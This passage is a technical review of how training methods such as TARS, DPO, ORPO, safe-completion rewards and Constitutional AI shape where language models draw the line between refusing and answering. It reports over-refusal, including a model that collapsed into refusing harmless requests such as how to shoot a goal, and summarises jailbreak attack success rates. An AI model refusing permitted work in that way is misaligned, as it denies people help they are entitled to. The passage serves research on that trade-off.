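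The reinforcement learning stage uses 2,000 requests and two rewards. For a harmful request, OpenAI's moderation tool gives the final response a harm score m between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if m is below 0.1 and 1 − m otherwise. For a harmless request, a general reward model scores how well the response does the task. In both cases, the reward is 0 if the response's reasoning lacks the proper opening and closing markers. The model samples eight responses to each request, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

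This experiment used a β of 0.001. At that value, by the log-odds formula, even a reward gap of 0.01 would eventually shift the log-odds of refusal by 10. The penalty therefore probably did little to keep the boundary from moving, and the mixture of requests and the length of training probably mattered more.

#### Collapse into refusal

When Kim and colleagues used only harmful requests, the reward soon reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. Many responses to a harmful request can earn the full reward, including a refusal, an off-topic remark and an empty response. As in SFT on refusals alone, nothing discouraged the model from refusing everything. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, the model reasoned that instructions might be risky and declined to give any. When the SFT examples included some with empty reasoning, the model learned to skip its reasoning and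 replied that it couldn't help.

Adding harmless requests prevented this collapse. The researchers trained five versions in which harmful requests made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the total. Half of the harmless requests were everyday instructions, and half were requests from the easier part of OR-Bench that sound dangerous but aren't. The version trained on 50% harmful requests explained how to shoot a goal.

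As the share of harmful requests rose, the model resisted more attacks but also refused more of XSTest's harmless questions, so the mixture largely set the threshold for refusal. Including the ambiguous requests reduced refusals of harmless questions while resistance to attacks stayed about the same, at least when harmful requests made up half or more of the data. The model had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which agrees with the SFT results on choosing harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones.

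#### Comparison with other objectives

The researchers trained three other sets of models on the same five mixtures. They trained one with SFT on eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per request, another with a form of DPO on pairs ranked by the TARS rewards, and the third with reinforcement learning but no reasoning. They tested resistance to four automated attacks, using the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench.

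TARS had the best trade-off curve of the four. It resisted more attacks at the same rate of over-refusal, so its advantage came from more than a different threshold. Reinforcement learning without reasoning came next, ahead of SFT with reasoning. The SFT and DPO models hardly became safer as the share of harmful requests rose. These results suggest that reinforcement learning and reasoning each helped.

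SFT with reasoning resisted attacks better than reinforcement learning without reasoning when the attack used the model's weights, but worse when the attack rewrote a request after reading the model's responses. Among responses with complete reasoning from models trained on equal mixtures, the rewriting attack succeeded 5.6% of the time against TARS and 27.0% against SFT. The attack that uses the weights succeeded 7.2% of the time against TARS and 17.3% against SFT.

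The SFT comparison may be somewhat unfair. The SFT models used ten times the learning rate of the first SFT round, although the researchers had found that heavy SFT before reinforcement learning was harmful. They also tried one variant that selected the best responses and another with more training, but neither resisted attacks well. However, they report that SFT's performance depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of examples or the amount of training. The experiment supports TARS over the SFT settings they tried, on one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

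#### The wider internal margin

Kim and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations. They took last-layer activations for harmful requests altered by the attack that uses the weights, and for harmless XSTest questions, then reduced them to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. They fitted a line to separate the two groups with as wide a margin as possible, while allowing some errors. The margin was widest for TARS, which the researchers take as a sign that it distinguishes the two kinds of prompt better internally.

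This is weak evidence of better harm recognition. UMAP can stretch or compress distances, so the width of a margin in its output is a poor measure of the distance between the groups in the full activation space. The model also predicts its next token from the last layer, so the separation may reflect how the response will begin. And the altered requests contain strings of odd text that ordinary questions lack, which alone could separate the groups. The researchers didn't intervene on the activations to test whether the separation affects refusals.

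### Reinforcement learning and SFT in reasoning models

The small TARS model learned to reason during safety training, but in models that already reason well, safety training can damage that ability. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, December 2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on such models. SFT used the requests and example responses from the safety dataset STAR-1. Reinforcement learning used the same requests, but a general reward model scored the models' own reasoning and answers.

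The table gives scores on two safety tests, AttaQ and AIR-Bench, and two ability tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition).

| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| | SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
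| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| | SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning produced the safest version of each model, but its lead over SFT was only 0.02 to 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench. It also scored higher than SFT in mathematics, but the competition has only 30 problems, so a gain of three points is about one problem. On the science questions, it scored higher than SFT with one model and lower with the other.

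The choice of dataset made a larger difference to SFT. Training Qwen3-8B on another safety dataset, SafeChain, lowered its AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. Jia and colleagues suggest that SafeChain's looser filtering let in poor examples. They also found that STAR-1 helped an IBM Granite model much less than the DeepSeek model, perhaps because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 responses. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because it doesn't need example responses, but it depends on the quality of the reward model.

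Because the study didn't test over-refusal, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning improved discrimination. AIR-Bench counts every refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The collapse in the TARS experiment shows that this is a risk.

The models' uncertainty offers some indirect evidence that the training affected different requests differently. Jia and colleagues measured the entropy of the DeepSeek model's next-token probabilities, or how spread out they were, at words such as "wait" and "hmm", where reasoning often changes course. On harmful requests, entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.12 after SFT and to 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning made the model more certain on harmful requests than SFT did, and changed its mathematical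 reasoning less. But mathematics problems are far from the refusal boundary, so the result might not hold for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Rewarding safe output

All the rewards described so far leave a difficulty with dual-use requests, where neither a refusal nor a full answer is ideal. OpenAI's answer is safe-completion training, which the company used for GPT-5. A response earns a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

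r = h · s

The safety score measures how well the response follows a written policy, and it falls further for more serious violations. A response can get a high helpfulness score by doing the task, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

The scores in this example, for the pyrotechnics question, are invented. A full answer with exact figures might get h = 1 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A curt refusal might get h = 0.2 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.2. A general explanation that points to the manufacturer's data might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. If the three responses start out equally likely and β = 0.5, their probabilities at the optimum are 20%, 25% and 55%. The reward moves probability from the full answer and the refusal to the general explanation.

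The product still allows some violations. If a full answer broke the policy only slightly and scored s = 0.7, its reward of 0.7 would exceed the partial answer's 0.6. The boundary's location therefore depends on the safety scores given to minor violations.

#### The controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Both versions had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. The researchers then took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and sampled four responses per prompt from each version. An automated grader judged whether each response was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

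The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. It was slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use requests, and scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious ones. The scale gives a bare refusal 1, general safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so much of that gain probably comes from better refusals and doesn't necessarily mean that the model answered more malicious requests.

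The safe-completion version gave unsafe responses slightly more often on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the extra failures were less serious. If so, they could be the minor violations that the product of the two scores allows.

People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses and 87% of the other version's as safe. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. Clearly unsafe responses fell by a third as a share of all responses, so a larger number of mild failures can't explain the drop.

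The method was also tested on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless. In the controlled comparison, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of GPT-5's unsafe responses to these prompts, 14.7% posed moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This comparison is weaker evidence of the reward's effect, because GPT-5 and o3 also differ in design, data and ability.

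The controlled comparison is good evidence that rewarding safe output improves responses to dual-use requests. It is weaker evidence about the refusal boundary, because it doesn't include how often either version refused harmless requests. A model trained this way can become more useful by giving more helpful refusals or partial answers, and a simple refusal rate doesn't measure either improvement.

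### OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI still evaluates its models in these terms. The section on safe completions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) mainly measures the share of responses and actions that the company's policies allow. According to the card, GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is also more helpful on legitimate ones. Improvement on both indicates that the model is better at telling the two kinds of request apart, provided that the requests were comparable. However, the card evaluates the finished model, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps the section on safe completions.

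OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. This shifts the refusal boundary for a small group without imposing the extra refusals on everyone else.

Refusals can still change from one model to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how models responded to requests for help evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's separate safety classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike GPT-6 Astra in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with all production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the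 complete system would have missed the problem.

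## Direct training on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF, but the model generates no new responses during training. Each training example consists of a request x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. In safety data, y⁺ is often a refusal of a harmful request and y⁻ a harmful answer to it.

### From the RLHF optimum to the DPO loss

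Solving the formula for the optimal policy gave the reward as r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x). This is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed Z(x) with the Bradley–Terry model of choice. The model assumes that only the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

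P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* and maximizing the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −average of log σ(β · [D(y⁺) − D(y⁻)]), where D(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

The frozen reference model is normally the SFT model that training starts from, so D(y) is the change in the log-probability of response y since training began.

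The derivation also gives the ideal gap D(y⁺) − D(y⁻), meaning the gap that minimizes the loss. If people preferred the refusal 90% of the time, the reward difference would be log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, and with β = 0.1 the ideal gap would be 22. If a dataset records only one verdict per pair, the refusal wins 100% of the time and the ideal gap is infinite. The learning rate and the length of training then largely determine where the gap stops growing.

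### A lower loss with a less likely refusal

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' changes in log-probability, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Suppose that training with β = 0.1 lowers the refusal's log-probability by 4 and the harmful answer's by 18. The gap is then 14, and the loss falls to −log σ(1.4), or about 0.22, but the model is now 55 times less likely to write that refusal. Raising the refusal's log-probability by 14 and leaving the harmful answer's unchanged would give the same loss.

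D(y⁺) concerns one exact wording of a refusal, so it isn't always a problem if that wording becomes less likely. If the lost probability goes to other refusals, the model refuses as often as before. But the rejected response is also only one of many harmful answers, and the probability may go to other harmful answers instead.

The gradient explains why training doesn't correct this. For each pair, a training step pushes up log π(y⁺ | x) and pushes down log π(y⁻ | x), both with this strength:

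β · σ(−β · [D(y⁺) − D(y⁻)])

The σ factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.20 at a gap of 14. Training therefore slows once the gap between the two responses is large, regardless of how probable each response is.

### Likelihood displacement

Direct training on preference pairs can lower the probability of the preferred responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the lost probability goes to similar responses, and catastrophic if it goes to responses with the opposite meaning. To find the simplest case, they used DPO to train models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with responses of one token each.

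| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

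Displacement was catastrophic when the two responses had similar meanings. The token vectors used earlier to analyse SFT show why. The softmax denominator cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities, so a DPO step moves the last layer's activation h along w₊ − w₋, the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. (Steering makes the same kind of change without training.) Every other token's score then rises or falls according to how well its vector aligns with w₊ − w₋.

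In this example with invented vectors, the first number stands for denial and the second for emphasis. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (2, 0) − (3, 2) = (−1, −2), and h moves by that amount.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | (2, 0) | −2 | 85% | 24% |
| "Never" | (3, 2) | −7 | 10% | 0.02% |
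| "Yes" | (−2, 0) | +2 | 5% | 76% |

The model now strongly favours "No" over "Never", as it was trained to, and with β = 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.47. But "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so training the model away from "Never" also moved its activation away from denial, and "Yes" gained the most probability.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

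CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the last layer's activations over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. A higher score means the responses are more similar and predicts more displacement. The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by training on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement.

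### When both responses are refusals

Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can undo safety training. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, had each write two responses to every request in SORRY-Bench, and marked refusals as better than other responses. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, they used a general reward model to choose the better one. Because the models refused so often, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

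DPO on these pairs cut Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates fell similarly on new requests. The data contained no pairs in which a harmful answer was preferred to a refusal. The study didn't test harmless requests, so it can't show whether the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones also changed.

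Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term for the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Filtering by CHES score mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one answer. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two answers, lowered refusal rates.

Later papers broadly accept this account. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats it more cautiously, as evidence that similar pairs might contribute more to displacement than others. It also links displacement to DPO's tendency to make models worse at mathematics, where only a few responses are correct. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that the probabilities of both responses fell in a 410-million-parameter model, and that the lost probability moved to outputs the model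 was already confident about. This shift can't fully explain the loss of refusals, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct's usual response was a refusal.

The proposed remedies change either the loss or the data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for other losses in the same family that keep preferred responses likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses an SFT term, which largely suppressed the decline, although the study didn't run the same training without the term. It also cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none beat the original after correction for multiple tests, which is a reason to check the pairs before changing the loss. A trainer can also record the log-probability of the preferred responses during training, since the loss alone can't reveal displacement.

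### The dual-objective repair

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusals. It soon stops reinforcing the refusal, because the push weakens as the gap widens. It also puts no direct penalty on responses outside the pair, so a harmful answer unlike the rejected one can become more likely. Their replacement, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), trains the refusal and the harmful answer separately:

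L_DOOR = average of [−log π(y⁺ | x, first k tokens of y⁻) − (2/β) · log σ(−β · D(y⁻))]

The first term is SFT on a refusal that follows the opening of the harmful answer. The length of that opening, k, varies at random, so the model learns to stop and refuse even after it has begun to comply. The second term, called negative preference optimization, makes the harmful answer less likely than in the reference model, and its effect weakens as that answer becomes less likely.

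The table compares the two losses for three outcomes with the same gap, using β = 0.1 and leaving out the added tokens.

| Change in refusal's log-probability | Change in harmful answer's | DPO loss | Change in DOOR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −18 | 0.22 | −6.8 |
| 0 | −14 | 0.22 | −9.5 |
| +4 | −10 | 0.22 | −11.6 |

DPO treats the three outcomes as equally good, whereas DOOR favours the one in which the refusal becomes more likely. Displacement can still happen under DOOR, because the first outcome also lowers its loss, but the upward push on the refusal never weakens.

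The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with this loss and report much lower attack success rates, especially for attacks that write the start of the harmful answer for the model or add a disruptive suffix. A variant of the loss gives more weight to tokens typical of refusals, such as "Sorry".

The repair may bring back the over-refusal seen with SFT. Zhao, Cai and colleagues add everyday instructions from Alpaca to preserve general ability, but such data did little to prevent refusals of borderline requests in Xue and colleagues' experiments. The extra weight on "Sorry" could also increase over-refusal, as repeated openings did in Kim and Kim's models. Anyone who uses DOOR should therefore test the resulting model on borderline requests.

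### ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also combines SFT with a preference term, but it compares the two responses directly. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) begin *ORPO* with a weakness of plain SFT. When they trained a small model only on the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset, the rejected responses became more likely too, presumably because the two kinds share much of their style and subject. Their loss adds a penalty for this:

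L_ORPO = average of [L_SFT(y⁺) + λ · L_OR]

L_OR = −log σ(log [odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)]), where odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

L_SFT is the average loss per token. P(y) is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, so responses don't score lower merely for being long. ORPO needs no reference model, and it replaces the usual two stages, SFT then preference training, with one.

ORPO also penalizes displacement. Suppose P falls from 0.5 to 0.25 for a refusal and from 0.4 to 0.1 for a harmful answer. The odds ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3, which lowers L_OR from 0.51 to 0.29. But L_SFT rises from 0.69 to 1.39, so with λ = 0.1 the total loss rises from 0.74 to 1.42. The same change would lower DPO's loss because it widens the gap between the two responses.

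Hong and colleagues used λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, which leaves SFT as the main influence. Their tests mostly measured how well models follow ordinary instructions, so they provide little evidence about the refusal boundary. For studying that boundary, the most useful comparison is with SFT on the same preferred responses, because it isolates the effect of the added term.

### How the pairs set the direction

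With any of these losses, the choice of pairs determines which way training tries to move the boundary.

| Request | Preferred response | Rejected response | Intended movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Harmful answer | Towards refusing harmful requests |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | Needless refusal | Towards answering harmless requests |
| Harmful | Better refusal | Worse refusal | None |
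| Harmless | Better answer | Worse answer | None |

Preference pairs that only favour refusals resemble a constant reward gap, so they tend to shift the threshold. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO made a model follow safety policies more closely, but its accuracy on an over-refusal test fell from 91.84% to 80.67%. When the preference data was chosen by a more standard sampling method, safety reached 100%, but over-refusal accuracy fell as low as 51.82%. Combining pairs that favour refusing harmful requests with pairs that favour answering similar harmless ones rewards the model for telling them apart.

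CoCoNot, a dataset from Brahman and colleagues' paper *The Art of Saying No*, was an early attempt to use such harmless counterparts. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) describes the dataset's main part as requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, including unsafe ones, questions with false premises and questions that lack essential details. A second part, the contrast set, contains requests that resemble these but that a model should answer, such as how to break into the car detailing business. The researchers first trained Tulu-2 7B on the main part with SFT. Preference training on contrast data then reduced over-refusal more than any SFT method they had tried.

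#### The same pairs can move models in opposite directions

Later evidence shows that the right kinds of pairs don't guarantee the intended result. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) applied DPO to models after SFT on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers. They used 10,000 pairs for harmful prompts, with a refusal preferred to a harmful answer, and 10,000 pairs for harmless prompts, with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal. The test set contained 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts. The d′ and c values in the table follow from the published refusal rates.

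| Model | Stage | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 92.4% | 18.6% | 2.33 | −0.27 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 89.5% | 13.7% | 2.35 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SFT | 92.8% | 22.6% | 2.21 | −0.35 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 86.1% | 17.9% | 2.00 | −0.08 |
| ALLaM-7B | SFT | 92.3% | 16.5% | 2.40 | −0.23 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 88.1% | 16.3% | 2.16 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 92.8% | 22.0% | 2.23 | −0.34 |
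| | SFT, then DPO | 96.2% | 31.3% | 2.26 | −0.64 |

DPO moved Llama's threshold towards refusal and the other three models' thresholds towards compliance. It didn't clearly improve discrimination (d′) in any of the four models, and d′ fell by more than 0.2 in two. These are mostly single runs, and the automated judge agreed with the human labels on 88.7% of a sample of responses, so small differences may not be real.

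Zbib and colleagues also tried pairs for harmless prompts in which both answers were helpful. Such pairs don't directly train the model to avoid needless refusals. Two Llama models trained on these pairs, stored in different orders, refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts. The order may not have caused the difference, because the training software may have reshuffled the data, but the gap shows how unstable this method can be.

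The source of the refusals can matter too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) says the developers of a small language model first used human-written refusals as the preferred responses. The SFT model assigned this text a very low probability, and training towards it inflated the refusal rate and damaged other abilities. The developers then prompted the SFT model to write the refusals instead, and training on these taught it to refuse unsafe requests without the side effects.

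### DPO in Hausa

In a study of Hausa, a West African language, DPO seems to have corrected over-refusal without reducing safety. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on translated safety data. People had corrected 3,000 of the examples, and another 7,000 were raw machine translations. The researchers tested each version on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and used Google's Gemini to judge the responses.

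| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Language quality on harmful prompts | Helpfulness on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.096 | 0.021 | 0.256 |
| SFT, corrected data | 1.000 | 0.405 | 0.238 | 0.180 |
| SFT, then DPO, corrected data | 1.000 | 0.110 | 0.023 | 0.255 |
| SFT, all data | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.350 | 0.260 |
| SFT, then DPO, all data | 1.000 | 0.110 | 0.036 | 0.235 |

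DPO cut the false refusal rate to 0.110 with both datasets, but also made the refusals much less fluent. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO.

The sample responses suggest a simpler explanation, that DPO undid most of what SFT taught, including over-refusal. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the DPO models wrote garbled text about the shop and never refused. The judge was told to count any harmless response as safe, so the perfect refusal rate includes garbled responses. The DPO models also scored close to the untrained model on every measure, and some of their responses began with the same words as the untrained model's.

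The false refusal rates are also hard to interpret. The judge labelled each response to a harmless prompt as helpful, partial or refused, and the helpfulness score counted a partial answer as half. If only 11% of responses were refusals, the score should be at least 0.445, but the table gives 0.255 and 0.235, so the two measures must use different labels.

Displacement could have caused the loss of fluency, since DPO doesn't require either response in a pair to stay likely. The machine-translated part of the data contained pairs of two safe responses, which are prone to displacement. But the same loss occurred with the corrected data alone, where each pair contained a refusal and a harmful response. The study didn't record the probabilities needed to tell whether displacement was the cause.

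### DPO and reinforcement learning from one starting point

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Command, Cultivate*, compared DPO and reinforcement learning more directly by applying both to the same SFT model, a Llama3-8B fine-tuned on examples in which reasoning about safety precedes the response. To make preference pairs, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from this model and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. A correct response refused a harmful prompt or answered a harmless one. This gave 738 pairs, balanced between harmful and harmless prompts. They tested on 210 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, all in jailbreak style.

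*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, used a similar method on two Qwen3 reasoning models. Each model wrote its own safety guideline, then learned through SFT to follow it without seeing it. The researchers then trained the SFT models with DPO on 240 balanced pairs to correct their remaining errors.

The table shows both studies' results on WildJailbreak. The d′ and c values are approximate because their calculation treats every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal.

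| Model | Training | Unsafe answers avoided | Over-refusal avoided | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | SFT | 0.905 | 0.905 | 2.62 | 0.00 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 0.952 | 0.866 | 2.77 | −0.28 |
| | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.924 | 0.910 | 2.77 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 0.900 | 0.833 | 2.25 | −0.16 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 0.876 | 0.843 | 2.16 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT | 0.943 | 0.809 | 2.45 | −0.35 |
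| | SFT, then DPO | 0.943 | 0.819 | 2.49 | −0.33 |

For Llama3-8B, reinforcement learning improved both scores, while DPO improved safety more but also over-refused more. The two methods reached the same d′, so they differ in threshold. That difference amounts to only about 6 harmful and 9 harmless prompts, and the gains in d′ over SFT could be due to chance. The methods also used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The reward model for reinforcement learning learned from several pairs per prompt, 4,182 in all, and scored new responses from the model being trained, while DPO used one fixed pair per prompt.

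In the Qwen3 models, DPO changed little. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that it "shifts this balance rather than consistently improving it". Balanced pairs gave the best combined score, and using a larger share of harmful pairs didn't help. In one example, DPO corrected an unnecessary refusal. The 8-billion-parameter SFT model concluded in its written reasoning that a harmless story request was acceptable, but refused anyway. After DPO, the model wrote the story.

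DPO also reduced resistance to some automated attacks that adapt to their target. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, an attack that searches for readable ways to disguise harmful requests succeeded 54% of the time before training, 28% after SFT and 51% after DPO. Attacks succeeded more often after DPO than after SFT in three of the four combinations of model and attack. The ordinary WildJailbreak scores did not show this loss.

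### Why the results differ

The Hausa result probably differs because the model already wrote the language poorly. Its apparent precision came from responses that were neither useful answers nor real refusals. The other two studies used fluent models and made their preference pairs in similar ways, so something else must explain why their results disagree.

The results may differ partly because the models had different amounts left to correct after SFT. In both studies, prompts on which every sampled response was correct produced no pairs, so DPO trained only on prompts where the SFT model had made errors. Llama3-8B started with equal scores on safety and over-refusal, while both Qwen3 models started with more over-refusal than unsafe answers. DPO slightly reduced over-refusal in the Qwen3 models and increased it in Llama. Llama also had more pairs, which may have produced a larger shift.

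The model family may also matter. The Arabic study used the same kinds of pairs for every model, and there too DPO made Llama 3 8B refuse more and the Qwen models refuse less. Two studies are too few to establish a pattern, and Razin and colleagues saw Llama 3 8B refuse less when most of its pairs contained two refusals. A trainer therefore can't tell from the loss or the pairs alone whether DPO will make a model refuse more or less, and has to measure both errors on that model before and after training.

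## Training on written principles

Constitutional methods use a language model to make many of the judgements about which responses are good, based on written principles. Training still uses SFT, preference pairs or reinforcement learning, so it has the same weaknesses. Refusals that all begin alike can still cause over-refusal, and a reward that favours refusing everything still shifts the threshold towards refusal. Principles can improve the boundary only if they lead to better examples and rewards, or if the trained model learns to apply them itself.

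### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless model without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it requests written to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model complied. The researchers then had the model criticize its answer in light of a principle and rewrite it. In the new version, the model called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

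*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* had a model critique and revise its response to each of 182,831 requests four times, using one of 16 principles chosen at random each time. It then used supervised fine-tuning to train a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the SFT model wrote two responses to each harmful request, and a judge model chose between them according to another randomly drawn principle. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The reward came from a preference model trained on the judge's choices, which replaced human judgements about harm, and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

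The judge's confidence mattered as well as its choices. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the models trained on them gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. The Bradley–Terry model suggests why. If the judge prefers a refusal to an answer with probability q, the reward gap is:

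r_refuse − r_answer = log [q / (1 − q)]

By the log-odds formula with β = 0.5, the gap of 4.6 when q is 99% would multiply the odds of refusal by almost 10,000, while the gap of 0.41 when q is 60% would multiply them by only 2.25.

#### Fewer evasive answers

Anthropic's earlier model, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, often answered sensitive questions with stock phrases such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the human raters, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. The model trained on principles explained its objections instead, and they describe it as "virtually never evasive". Raters also found it less harmful than the earlier model.

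The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new model. Raters in the final tests were told to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, but the human labels used to train the earlier model predate that instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better definition of a good response, which human raters could have applied too. A model can also explain its refusals well and still refuse too much, but the results consist mainly of raters' preferences and harmfulness scores and don't include an over-refusal rate.

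Too much training on this reward made the model harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or made it add stock reassurances to most of its responses. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples. Increasing the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores.

### Deliberative alignment

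Constitutional AI can train a model without teaching it the principles. Two constitutions that led to the same revisions and the same choices by the judge would produce the same model. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of a safety policy. Guan and colleagues developed it for the o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models.

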